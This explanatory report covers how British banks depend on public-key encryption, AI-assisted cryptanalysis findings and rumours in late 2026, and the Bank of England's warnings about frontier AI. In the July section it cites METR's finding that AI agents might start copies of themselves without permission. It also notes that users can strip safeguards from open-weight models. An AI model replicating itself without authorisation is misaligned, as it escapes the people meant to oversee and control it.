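# Bank of England and other central bank warnings about AI and bank encryption, November and December 2026

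## How do banks use encryption, and who supervises them in Britain?

In late November 2026, reports spread that artificial intelligence (AI) companies held unpublished mathematical results that could weaken the encryption protecting banks and governments, and the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, pressed financial firms to replace that encryption sooner. This encryption is public-key cryptography, which encrypts and signs messages with a pair of keys, one published and one secret, so that strangers can communicate securely. Its intended successor is post-quantum cryptography, a group of public-key methods designed to resist attack by both quantum and ordinary computers. The harm to a bank if the current methods failed would depend on where the bank uses them, and an ordinary payment passes through most of those places.

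### One payment, from phone to settlement

Suppose a customer uses a banking app to send £50 to a friend whose account is at another bank. The app first opens a protected connection to the bank's server using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects ordinary web pages. The server sends the app a certificate, a file that links the bank's name to a public key. The certificate is signed by a company whose public key is already stored on the phone. The server then signs part of the exchange with the secret key that matches the bank's public key, which an impostor who had only copied the certificate could not do.

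The phone and server next need a key that nobody else has. Bulk encryption is symmetric, meaning that the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. The usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is fast enough for heavy traffic and uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The two machines start without a shared key, and an eavesdropper could read one sent unencrypted, so they create it through key exchange. Each machine picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends only the public value. Each then combines the other's public value with its own secret number to get the same result, from which they derive the AES key. An eavesdropper who records both public values cannot work out the key without solving a hard mathematical problem.

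From then on, the phone encrypts the payment instruction with AES and attaches a short check value that depends on the key and on every character of the message. If anyone alters the amount or the account number on the way, the check fails and the server rejects the message. The customer still has to prove who they are with a password and usually a one-time code or a secret stored on the phone. This description of the phone's connection follows *Cryptographic Stack in Modern Interbank Payment Systems*, an article by a practitioner who was a project manager on the redevelopment of Britain's payments infrastructure in 2006. The article calls the example "somewhat idealized", and banks differ in the details.

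The customer's bank checks that the £50 is there, puts a hold on it and sends a message to Faster Payments, the British system for instant transfers. Pay.UK operates the system, and the company Vocalink runs its central computers. Vocalink passes the message to the friend's bank. Pay.UK's *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026) gives that bank a few seconds to accept or reject it. If the bank accepts, it credits the friend's account and sends its answer back by the same route. The customer's bank then takes the £50, and it must tell the customer the outcome within 15 seconds. No money has yet moved between the banks. *How do bank payments work* (2016), by the app-based bank Monzo, calls this stage "simply an exchange of electronic messages".

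The customer's bank now owes the friend's bank £50, and the two banks have many other debts to each other. The system's operator normally works out a single net figure for each bank three times each banking day, and the Bank of England moves that sum between the accounts that banks hold with it. These net transfers averaged about £1.9 billion a day for Faster Payments in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. Each bank that settles directly also caps what it can owe and keeps cash equal to the cap in a separate account, so the other banks still get their money if it fails to pay.

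Pay.UK lists points where Faster Payments depends on public-key certificates. For instance, bank staff need one to log in and download settlement reports, and a company that submits a file of payments directly must sign the file.

Banks use CHAPS for large payments. The Bank of England runs the system, which settles each payment individually and in real time. CHAPS carries about 0.5% of British payments by number and 92% by value. In 2024 it handled about 208,000 payments a day, with an average value of £1.7 million. According to the Bank of England's (2023) assessment of its own services, payment instructions reach it over the network of Swift, a messaging cooperative owned by financial institutions. Messages are encrypted before they leave the bank, according to Swift's *Information security*, and certificates and digital signatures let the recipient check who sent a message and whether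 it was altered. The signing keys are kept in hardware security modules, physically protected devices that generate, store and use keys, which Swift offers to banks (*Securing your messaging flows*).

Large-value payment systems in general divide the work in the same way, according to *Project Leap* (2025), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Public-key methods identify the parties and set up the keys, and AES then encrypts the bulk of the data. Besides checking signatures, banks often require a second employee to approve a large payment, and they hold back a small share of payments for fraud checks. But these controls depend on the bank being able to tell which messages are genuine.

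### The hard problems underneath

A public-key system needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractical in reverse. RSA, a widely used system named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, uses multiplication. The owner of the keys picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n = pq along with an exponent e. The owner keeps secret a second exponent d, chosen so that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone can encrypt a number m by computing mᵉ and keeping the remainder after division by n. To decrypt it, the owner raises that remainder to the power d and again takes the remainder after division by n, which gives m.

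For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33. If e = 3, d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the recipient divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and then calculate d. The n in Swift's certificates has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, according to *Cryptographic Stack in Modern Interbank Payment Systems*, and RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a number of that size.

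A digital signature uses the same arithmetic in reverse. The sender computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message that changes completely if one character changes, and raises the hash to the secret power d to produce the signature. Anyone can raise the signature to the public power e and compare the result with a hash of the message they received. If the two match, the holder of the secret key signed the message and nobody has altered it since.

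Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the multiplication of primes with a rule for adding points on a curve. Given an agreed point G, computing kG (G added to itself k times) is easy. Recovering k from G and kG, known as the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, is believed to be hard. The phone's key exchange commonly relies on this. The phone keeps a number a secret and sends aG, the server keeps a number b secret and sends bG, and both can then compute abG. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that give the same protection, which saves time and storage.

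Lattice-based cryptography is the family of mathematical methods behind the main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and these methods use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. In one common design, the owner of the keys publishes a long list of linear equations whose unknowns are secret whole numbers, with a small random error added to each answer. The elimination method taught in schools would find the secret if the answers were exact, but the errors turn the task into finding the grid point nearest to a given point. Nobody has published a fast general method for doing that.

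No one has proved that factoring, elliptic-curve logarithms or lattice problems are hard. People trust that they are because capable researchers have looked for shortcuts for decades without finding one good enough. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer, which calculates with quantum-mechanical states, would solve factoring and discrete logarithms quickly. This would defeat the older systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Quantum computers weaken AES much less, and longer keys restore its safety margin, as BIS notes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began its search for replacements in 2016 and issued the first three standards in August 2024. Two rely on lattice problems, one for agreeing keys and one for signatures. The third, also for signatures, relies on hash functions.

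Lattice problems were chosen on the judgement that neither quantum nor ordinary computers can solve them quickly. A new mathematical discovery could overturn that judgement, and one could also break RSA without a quantum computer. Results from AI systems are therefore relevant to a programme that began as a response to quantum computers.

### What counts as a break

Some findings in cryptanalysis, the study of ways to break or weaken encryption and digital signatures, are much more serious than others. A theoretical weakness means that breaking a method would take less work than its designers intended, though it may still take far more than any existing computer can do. A practical attack is one that someone can carry out against systems in use, with the equipment and time available to them.

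Attacks on SHA-1, a hash function once used in most web certificates, took twelve years to go from theory to practice. In 2005 the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed that finding two messages with the same SHA-1 fingerprint would take less effort than the function was designed to require. Nobody published such a pair until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. Browser makers and certificate companies had spent much of the time in between moving to a successor. There is no guarantee that the gap would be as long for another algorithm.

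A flaw in one product does not weaken the mathematics of the encryption it uses. In 2014 researchers found a bug, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, software that much of the web used for TLS. The bug could leak the contents of a server's memory, including secret keys. Operators updated the software and replaced their certificates, and could keep using RSA because the bug had not weakened it. A general break in RSA could not be patched this way, because every product that uses RSA would need a different method.

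Cryptographic failures can also disrupt a bank's work without an attack. On 31 July 2024 an expired certificate in the Bank of England's own systems disrupted CHAPS settlement for 91 minutes, according to the Bank's *RTGS and CHAPS Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The Bank kept CHAPS open for about an hour longer, and all the payments settled that day. Work on certificates caused another interruption, lasting 24 minutes, in February 2025. Replacing cryptography in a hurry would carry a similar operational risk.

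### Stored messages and forged signatures

A spy who cannot read a bank's encrypted traffic today can still keep a copy. The copy includes the public values from the key exchange, so anyone who later learns to solve the mathematical problem behind them could recover that session's AES key and read the data it protected. Officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The Bank of England listed it among the risks of quantum computing in a 2025 paper on its approach to new technology. The paper said malicious actors may be doing this, but did not say the Bank had observed it.

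The damage depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A one-time login code is useless within minutes, but a mortgage file stays sensitive for years, and the BIS says financial data must often stay confidential for decades. Suppose a bank sends a mortgage file in 2026 using a key exchange that is broken in 2033, and an attacker records the transmission. Changing the key exchange in 2030 would protect the bank's later messages, but the attacker could still decrypt the file recorded in 2026.

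Anyone who can compute a bank's secret signing key from its public one can forge instructions that recipients will take as genuine, and the harm is immediate. CHAPS payments are irrevocable, so the sending bank could not simply recall the money. A bank avoids this risk if it has already replaced its signing keys with sound ones and its counterparties refuse the old ones. Banks with long-lived secrets therefore have a reason to change key exchange early, even if a break looks distant. They can safely wait longer to replace signatures, but only if the estimated date of the break is right.

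### Which British bodies can bind firms

The Bank of England's powers vary by role. It runs CHAPS and sets the rules that the more than 35 organisations connected directly to the system must follow. It also supervises financial market infrastructure, the payment, clearing and settlement systems that financial firms jointly depend on. Under the Banking Act 2009 it can give directions to payment systems that the Treasury has recognised for supervision, and since 2023 it has had a general power to write rules for clearing houses and the depositories that settle securities trades. The Bank of England (2026) reported to Parliament that between June 2025 and February 2026 it fined Vocalink, the company behind the Faster Payments computers, £11.9 million for failing to comply fully with a direction.

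The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, can make rules, impose requirements on a single firm and fine a firm that breaks them. Much of what it publishes creates no new rules. Supervisory statements explain how the PRA expects firms to meet existing rules, and letters to chief executives draw their attention to a concern. A firm that ignores either can still expect questions from its supervisors. The Bank of England describes its approach as technology-agnostic, meaning that its rules do not usually require or forbid particular technologies. A bank can therefore have a legal duty to manage the risks in its systems without any rule that names a type of encryption.

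The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole, works through other regulators and cannot give orders to a bank. It can direct the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to use tools that Parliament has specified. It can also make recommendations to them, which they must either follow or publicly explain rejecting. The FPC's standard for disruption is that the system should complete critical payments on the day they fall due, and the Bank judges CHAPS against that standard.

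The FCA, which is separate from the Bank, regulates how financial firms treat their customers and how markets operate. It also supervises many payment companies outside the PRA's remit. It too can make rules and impose fines. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA share powers over technology suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial sector. Those powers could matter for encryption because banks buy many of the products that contain their cryptography.

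The Treasury Committee and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can influence firms but cannot set rules for them. The Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of the House of Commons, can call officials and executives to give evidence and can publish recommendations. Ministers and regulators usually reply to these. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the British government's technical authority on cyber security. It publishes guidance, including a timetable for moving to post-quantum cryptography. A bank that misses one of the timetable's dates breaks no rule unless a regulator has made that date a requirement.

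## What had been made public about AI and code-breaking by early December 2026?

By early December 2026, researchers had published several results in cryptanalysis obtained with help from AI models. None broke a system that banks are known to use. Other discoveries, which do concern encryption in use, remained secret. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, confirmed on 5 December that these discoveries existed but did not name the algorithms involved. The rumours of late November mixed the published and secret work, and added claims that neither supports.

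### Results published between July and September

On 28 July Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based method for digital signatures. The attack made working out a signer's secret key considerably easier than the designers had intended. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as an addition to its 2024 post-quantum standards, and the design had survived two years of expert review.

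Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. It had also consulted academics and given advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 29 July, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, found no replies to the announcement on NIST's public forum and no independent reproduction of the attack. Later that day, HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their method.

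No bank had to change anything, because HAWK was still a candidate and nobody had deployed it. HAWK also relies on a different lattice problem from the two lattice standards, so the flaw did not imply that those standards were flawed. But one researcher with an AI model had found a serious flaw that two years of specialist review had missed. The same announcement covered a finding about AES, the cipher that encrypts most of a bank's traffic. Anthropic said its results affected no production systems.

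Two factoring records came next. Researchers measure progress against RSA with a list of test numbers that RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991. In September PostQuantum.com, a site about the move to post-quantum cryptography, ran a report headed *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, while RSA-896 has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. In 2020 a team had factored a test number with 250 decimal digits.

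According to Barlark's *Scott Aaronson Is Virtually Certain. The Evidence Is Not Available* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used Claude to coordinate the computing capacity for factoring the 270-digit number and did not discover a new algorithm. Barlark is a weak source because it is a satirical site written by an AI model, though this article draws on an explainer in *MIT Technology Review*. Its account does fit the size of the advance, since a much faster factoring method would probably have produced a bigger jump than ten digits.

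Nobody protects data with the test numbers, so factoring them exposed no one's data. The RSA keys in Swift's certificates have 617 digits, and with known methods, longer numbers are much harder to factor. The records are a reason to retire very short keys, but are not evidence that anyone can factor the keys banks use.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its AI agents, under human supervision, had found two weaknesses in systems that use 1,024-bit RSA. This too comes from Barlark, which names no product and stresses that a weakness is not a break. Such a weakness can be in the product rather than in the mathematics of RSA, as Heartbleed was. Keys of 1,024 bits were already out of date. Public web certificates have had to use at least 2,048 bits since 2014, although old equipment can keep short keys for much longer. The DeepMind result may matter to an organisation with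 old equipment that has been neglected, but it does not show that 2,048-bit RSA is unsafe.

### Aaronson's post of 25 November

Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies the theory of quantum computing and writes a blog. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had "bombshells" relevant to cryptanalysis. He based this on what several sources he considered reliable had told him. According to Barlark, *MIT Technology Review* found no evidence beyond rumour, though it thought the rumour was "probably" credible.

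Aaronson also predicted in his post that some of the companies' algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Many readers took this forecast as news that a break had already happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that much of the early alarm came from misreading Aaronson, and says that "cracked" is the wrong word for what the companies found.

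Five days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that he had been almost certain about one result, on lattices. He had also heard a great many rumours of worse things, which he could neither dismiss nor trace to their origin. He had "no specific information" about whether the companies held anything that put current encryption in imminent danger. He said he had spoken up only because commenters on his blog asked him directly and he refused to lie.

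The rumour spread quickly and grew. Elon Musk repeated it, and by the weekend of 28 and 29 November people were claiming that AI had cracked factoring and that financial data was at risk. *The Guardian* published an article on the subject on 28 November. Such claims were easier to believe because an Anthropic mathematician had used Claude earlier that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof does not provide a way to factor large numbers. Cryptographers had long been able to assume the hypothesis was true when designing attacks, and doing so had not produced a fast attack.

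Another version of the story, reported as rumour in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), was that AI models were close to settling P versus NP. This problem, open for 55 years, asks whether every question whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Factoring is a question whose answer is quick to check. A proof that the answer to P versus NP is yes, if it came with a usable method, would endanger RSA, elliptic curves and the post-quantum standards, while a proof that the answer is no would leave encryption as it was. Neither the papers that Anthropic released on 30 November nor the companies' later statement contains a solution.

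### From the rumour to the papers

More than a week before Aaronson wrote about the result he was nearly sure of, Anthropic had shared it with several outside cryptographers. Sharing a sensitive result with more experts so they can check it also makes it harder to keep secret. Anthropic shared this one on 16 November, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who review new attacks and advise on how to respond.

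Charles Hoskinson, who runs a cryptocurrency company, was one of the people briefed. He posted a hash of the main paper's title, which would let him prove later that he had known the title without having to reveal it at the time. A hash conceals a text only if nobody can guess the text. Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash, which revealed the paper's subject before the paper was made public.

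On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to CIRG's website, which promised a forthcoming statement. Many people took this for an announcement, and Weis had to explain that it was not, and that CIRG had no official link to Anthropic. Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography the next day, and CIRG published its assessment. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had waited once the rumours were circulating, since the result posed no imminent threat.

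### What the lattice papers concluded

The papers deal with two types of lattice. A structured lattice has an algebraic pattern, which lets a short key describe a large grid. An unstructured lattice has no such pattern, so its keys are longer, but an attacker has less to exploit. NIST chose structured lattices for its two lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Short keys reduce the computing resources these standards need.

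Anthropic's main conclusion is that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, a description of how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. When the work grows exponentially, each small increase in the problem's size multiplies it, so designers can stay ahead of attackers by making keys slightly longer. When it grows polynomially, doubling the size multiplies the work by only a fixed factor. Quasi-polynomial growth is between the two, but much closer to polynomial. Cryptographers had believed that structured lattices were far more resistant to quantum computers than this.

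An algorithm's growth rate does not show how much computation it needs at any particular size. Suppose one courier charges £1 a parcel, and another charges a £1 million joining fee and then a penny a parcel. The second is cheaper only for a customer who sends more than about a million parcels. Anthropic's algorithm is like the second courier. Against the current NIST standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, according to CIRG, and those were already far beyond practical reach. The result also describes the effect of enlarging the standards in one particular way, but their higher security levels enlarge them in another.

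Aaronson gave three reasons why the result was no imminent danger to current encryption. The attack needs a quantum computer, its overheads are so large that even a machine able to break RSA could not run it in practice, and the systems that use structured lattices today do not rely on them alone. They typically combine a lattice-based key exchange with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker has to break both. This helps against an attacker with ordinary computers who finds a flaw in the lattice half, but it would give little protection against someone with a quantum computer powerful enough to run Anthropic's attack, who could also break the elliptic-curve half.

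The other conclusions were more reassuring. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence in their favour, since a capable searcher had looked for weaknesses and found none.

CIRG mentioned one other line of work involving ordinary computers, a set of recent attacks on structured lattices that are separate from Anthropic's papers. They use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles always take exponentially long to solve. The attacks' running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially, and CIRG did not suggest that anyone could use them to break the NIST standards.

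The first reports could still give readers opposite impressions. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the research weakened the mathematics behind two standards "only slightly", referring to the standards at the sizes people use. Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", because he was describing the theoretical guarantee that had justified choosing them. Anthropic made both points itself, saying that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems and that they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

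Both CIRG and Aaronson expect improvements to the algorithm, which may bring the theory closer to a usable attack. CIRG leaves open whether these will make the actual standards easier to break. Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices and accept the longer keys. He recalled asking years earlier why the standards took the risk of extra structure, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him.

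CIRG nevertheless advised organisations to continue replacing their older systems. A quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than it would need for Anthropic's attack, so a bank that delayed because of the papers would be keeping the weaker method. The group also recommended using the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that owners can quickly swap one method for another. It asked NIST to standardise more public-key methods based on different kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

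### The discoveries that stayed secret

The rumour said that current encryption was in danger. The lattice papers concern its intended replacement, so if they had been the only discoveries, the rumour would have been largely wrong about banks. But on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said these did not create an immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin noted that the agencies did not make clear whether they meant Anthropic's papers.

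The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The *Financial Times* reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries.

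The two companies confirmed this on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found, "in recent months", weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in a particular product. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that they had restricted access to the findings, that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

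Aaronson's central claim of 25 November, that the two companies he named held unpublished results relevant to cryptanalysis, was therefore right. His prediction that some of these results would break deployed systems remained unproven, because the weaknesses may be only theoretical. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December, before the joint statement, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Nothing in the joint statement contradicts this.

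The claim most important to banks was that AI could break RSA on ordinary computers. The four lattice papers do not support it, since they are not about RSA and their attack needs a quantum computer. The factoring records give it very little support. The joint statement neither confirms nor excludes it. The companies' recommended remedy, post-quantum cryptography, does not replace AES, so the weaknesses are probably in an older public-key method such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA suggested longer RSA keys in its guidance of 2 December as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. It would be unlikely to suggest that if it knew of a general, practical break in RSA, though it might if the weakness were in elliptic curves or affected only shorter RSA keys.

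It is also unclear what sort of computer an attacker would need. The discovery might make the older systems easier to break on ordinary computers, though still too hard for anyone to break today. Or it might allow a smaller quantum computer than researchers had expected to break them, which would bring forward a danger that banks already know about. Both possibilities fit the public statements. The first would be more surprising, because the plans for replacing public-key cryptography assume that ordinary computers cannot break it.

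Outsiders can check the lattice papers, but for the secret discoveries they have only the word of the people who know about them. Not all of these people are independent sources, since the companies told the US government, and Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The best evidence that the weaknesses are real is that two competing companies reported finding them separately, and both now intend to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Before the discoveries, they had expected to take several more years.

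Cryptographers disagree with this degree of secrecy, at least as a general policy. CIRG had asked AI companies to tell the field what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent, because this would help people judge how far to trust those systems. The companies argue that publishing a method would help attackers before organisations have had time to change their systems. They also argue that the research should continue. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

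On 6 December Axios reported that the Trump administration had asked the leading AI companies to pause their research into cryptography, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Reuters confirmed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused it, according to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

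## What had the Bank of England said about frontier AI before November 2026?

Before November 2026 the Bank of England had warned about AI and about the failure of encryption, mostly as separate dangers. It thought attackers would use frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to find flaws in software, and that quantum computers could one day break public-key cryptography. The November rumours concerned a third danger, that AI would find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The Bank did not raise this in its main statements on frontier AI between April and July.

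### Separate risks in 2025

In 2025 the Bank of England covered AI, quantum computing and distributed ledgers (shared records that several organisations update together) in separate sections of one report. The AI risks it listed included cyber attacks, firms' reliance on outside suppliers and the chance that many firms' systems would behave alike in a crisis. Its evidence was mainly about how widely firms used AI. In a 2024 survey, 75% of responding firms were using it, mostly for less important tasks.

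The Bank discussed encryption in relation to quantum computing, which it said could make obsolete the public-key methods "underpinning the entire financial system". It was unsure when this could happen. Some in the industry expected useful quantum computers to take decades, but recent advances might cut that to years. The Bank also warned that post-quantum methods might be too slow for payment systems.

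The Bank wanted preparations to start immediately but gave firms no specific tasks. It compared the work to replacing LIBOR, an interest rate once written into contracts throughout finance. Its own staff had written scenarios for quantum risks and were testing a briefing for supervisors.

The report made one connection between quantum computing and AI, which was that quantum computers could worsen AI-assisted fraud and cyber attacks by speeding up calculation. In the cryptanalysis of 2026 those roles were reversed, as researchers used AI to look for ways to break encryption.

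### From banks' own AI to attackers' AI

In spring 2026 the FPC was still concerned mainly with how financial firms themselves used AI. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, published on 1 April, the committee considered four sources of risk: decisions by banks and insurers, trading, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. It saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, partly because firms found these systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to study AI systems that can act on their own in payments and financial markets.

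The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter on the day the record came out. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing of the sector. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use AI, for firms to use in their own exercises.

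The Bank soon became most concerned about attackers. Its governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told the Treasury Committee in July that the Bank had been focused on frontier AI and cyber security since the release of Mythos, the model Anthropic later used to find the attack on HAWK.

On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA issued a joint statement. In the text published by the FCA, they said current models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled practitioner and worked faster, at larger scale and at lower cost. They gave no test results to support this. They warned that criminals could use these abilities to threaten firms, their customers and financial stability, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed.

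The statement told boards to learn enough about frontier AI to direct spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support. It said firms should fix more flaws, fix them faster, and keep track of software from outside suppliers, including open-source software. Firms also had to limit access to their networks and data, and be able to recover quickly from an attack. The three authorities suggested checking insurance cover. They did not mention encryption or quantum computing.

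According to a note at the end, the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. But the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) called it a clear signal of how the FCA expected firms to apply existing rules.

### The evidence published in July

Two months later, the Bank set out its evidence in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Much of it came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Two years earlier, frontier models could complete only short cyber tasks. AISI found that the latest ones could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems with little human help. In one test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about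 12 hours. The newest models also completed two simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed.

Software makers supplied the rest of the evidence. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. These figures show how much repair work AI can create, although many of the possible flaws might be harmless or false alarms.

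The Bank cautioned that AISI's tests did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-protected bank, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. It also cited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had found that AI agents at leading companies might be able to start running copies of themselves without permission but could not do so robustly. The July evidence therefore supported a narrower claim than the May statement had made. There was strong evidence that models could find and exploit flaws under test conditions, but much weaker evidence that they could carry out real attacks.

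But the Bank did not expect these limits to last. The FPC thought the danger would depend on how quickly the models improved, how soon criminals could get them and how well firms adapted, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). Companies were restricting access to their most capable models, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might be only four to eight months behind. Users could often easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Attackers also need to find only one flaw that defenders have missed.

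The Bank told firms not to treat frontier AI as a small addition to the existing cyber threat. It said they should plan for a permanently higher number of flaws and for faster repairs, while still testing the repairs properly. It recognised that this would be hard for smaller firms, which have fewer specialists and often depend on suppliers for fixes, and it supported shared tools to help them.

### How one attack could spread through the financial system

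The Bank argues that this is a risk to the whole system because banks share technology. They buy services from many of the same suppliers, use many of the same software components, and depend on the same energy and telecoms networks.

Suppose ten banks use one company to process payment messages, and an attacker exploits a flaw in its software. The company shuts down the service to contain the damage, so all ten banks lose it, even if the attacker was targeting only one. The company may not have enough engineers to help them all at once, so some wait longer. Customers' payments are late, and the businesses expecting the money may be unable to pay their own bills. If nobody can tell how far the attack has spread, people may lose confidence in banks that are working normally.

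The Bank's July report described how disruption could reach many firms through a compromised supplier, a precautionary shutdown or simultaneous difficulty in restoring systems. In a severe case, the disruption could affect payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and uncertainty about its extent could weaken confidence more widely.

Software patches can cause problems even without an attack, because each one can introduce an error or fail to work with another system, and firms that hurry have less time to test. The Bank of England recorded the FPC's view that patching could "itself become a source of systemic operational risk".

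The FPC considered three scenarios. In the best, large firms and suppliers find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, though constant repairs strain staff and firms come to depend on a few AI companies for defence. In the second, big banks protect themselves well but smaller shared suppliers do not, so an attack on one supplier still affects several banks. In the worst, models improve rapidly, criminals get them quickly and firms fail to keep up. The number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply, and attackers can exploit the same flaw at several firms at once.

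This reasoning applies especially well to encryption, because banks with different suppliers still rely on the same few public-key methods. A practical break in one method could expose them all. The Bank did not make this argument in its July discussion of AI, and its advice to patch faster would help little against such a break.

### Bailey's letter of 9 July

Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, had written to Bailey on 25 June about frontier AI and cyber security. Bailey's reply drew largely on the evidence in the July report. He added that until then the most capable models seemed to have been used mainly for good, to find and repair flaws, and that their cost could limit use by attackers with little money.

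Bailey told the committee that firms should plan for the loss of an outside supplier and make sure they could restore their services. The Bank was also considering whether to expect more of systems that matter to financial stability. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reconstructs its systems from empty machines in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in that could provide a minimum service while the main facility was down.

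Either measure could help after an attack that destroyed a bank's data or shut down its computers, but it would not stop forged instructions if the rebuilt system still accepted a broken signature method.

The letter gave little indication of how prepared individual banks were. Bailey said information about particular firms was confidential, so he could describe only the Bank's overall assessment. He said many firms were already using AI to strengthen their defences, and that the Bank was doing the same for its own systems. The letter did not mention cryptography or quantum computers.

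### The link to encryption

The July *Financial Stability Report* linked frontier AI to the replacement of encryption on the last page of its chapter on AI. The Bank of England called frontier AI, cyber risk and preparation for quantum computers "converging challenges". It said the rapid progress of AI showed that other technologies, including quantum computing, might also advance faster than expected. It also said that a firm needs much of the same information to prepare for frontier AI and for quantum computers, because it must know which systems it has before it can protect or replace them.

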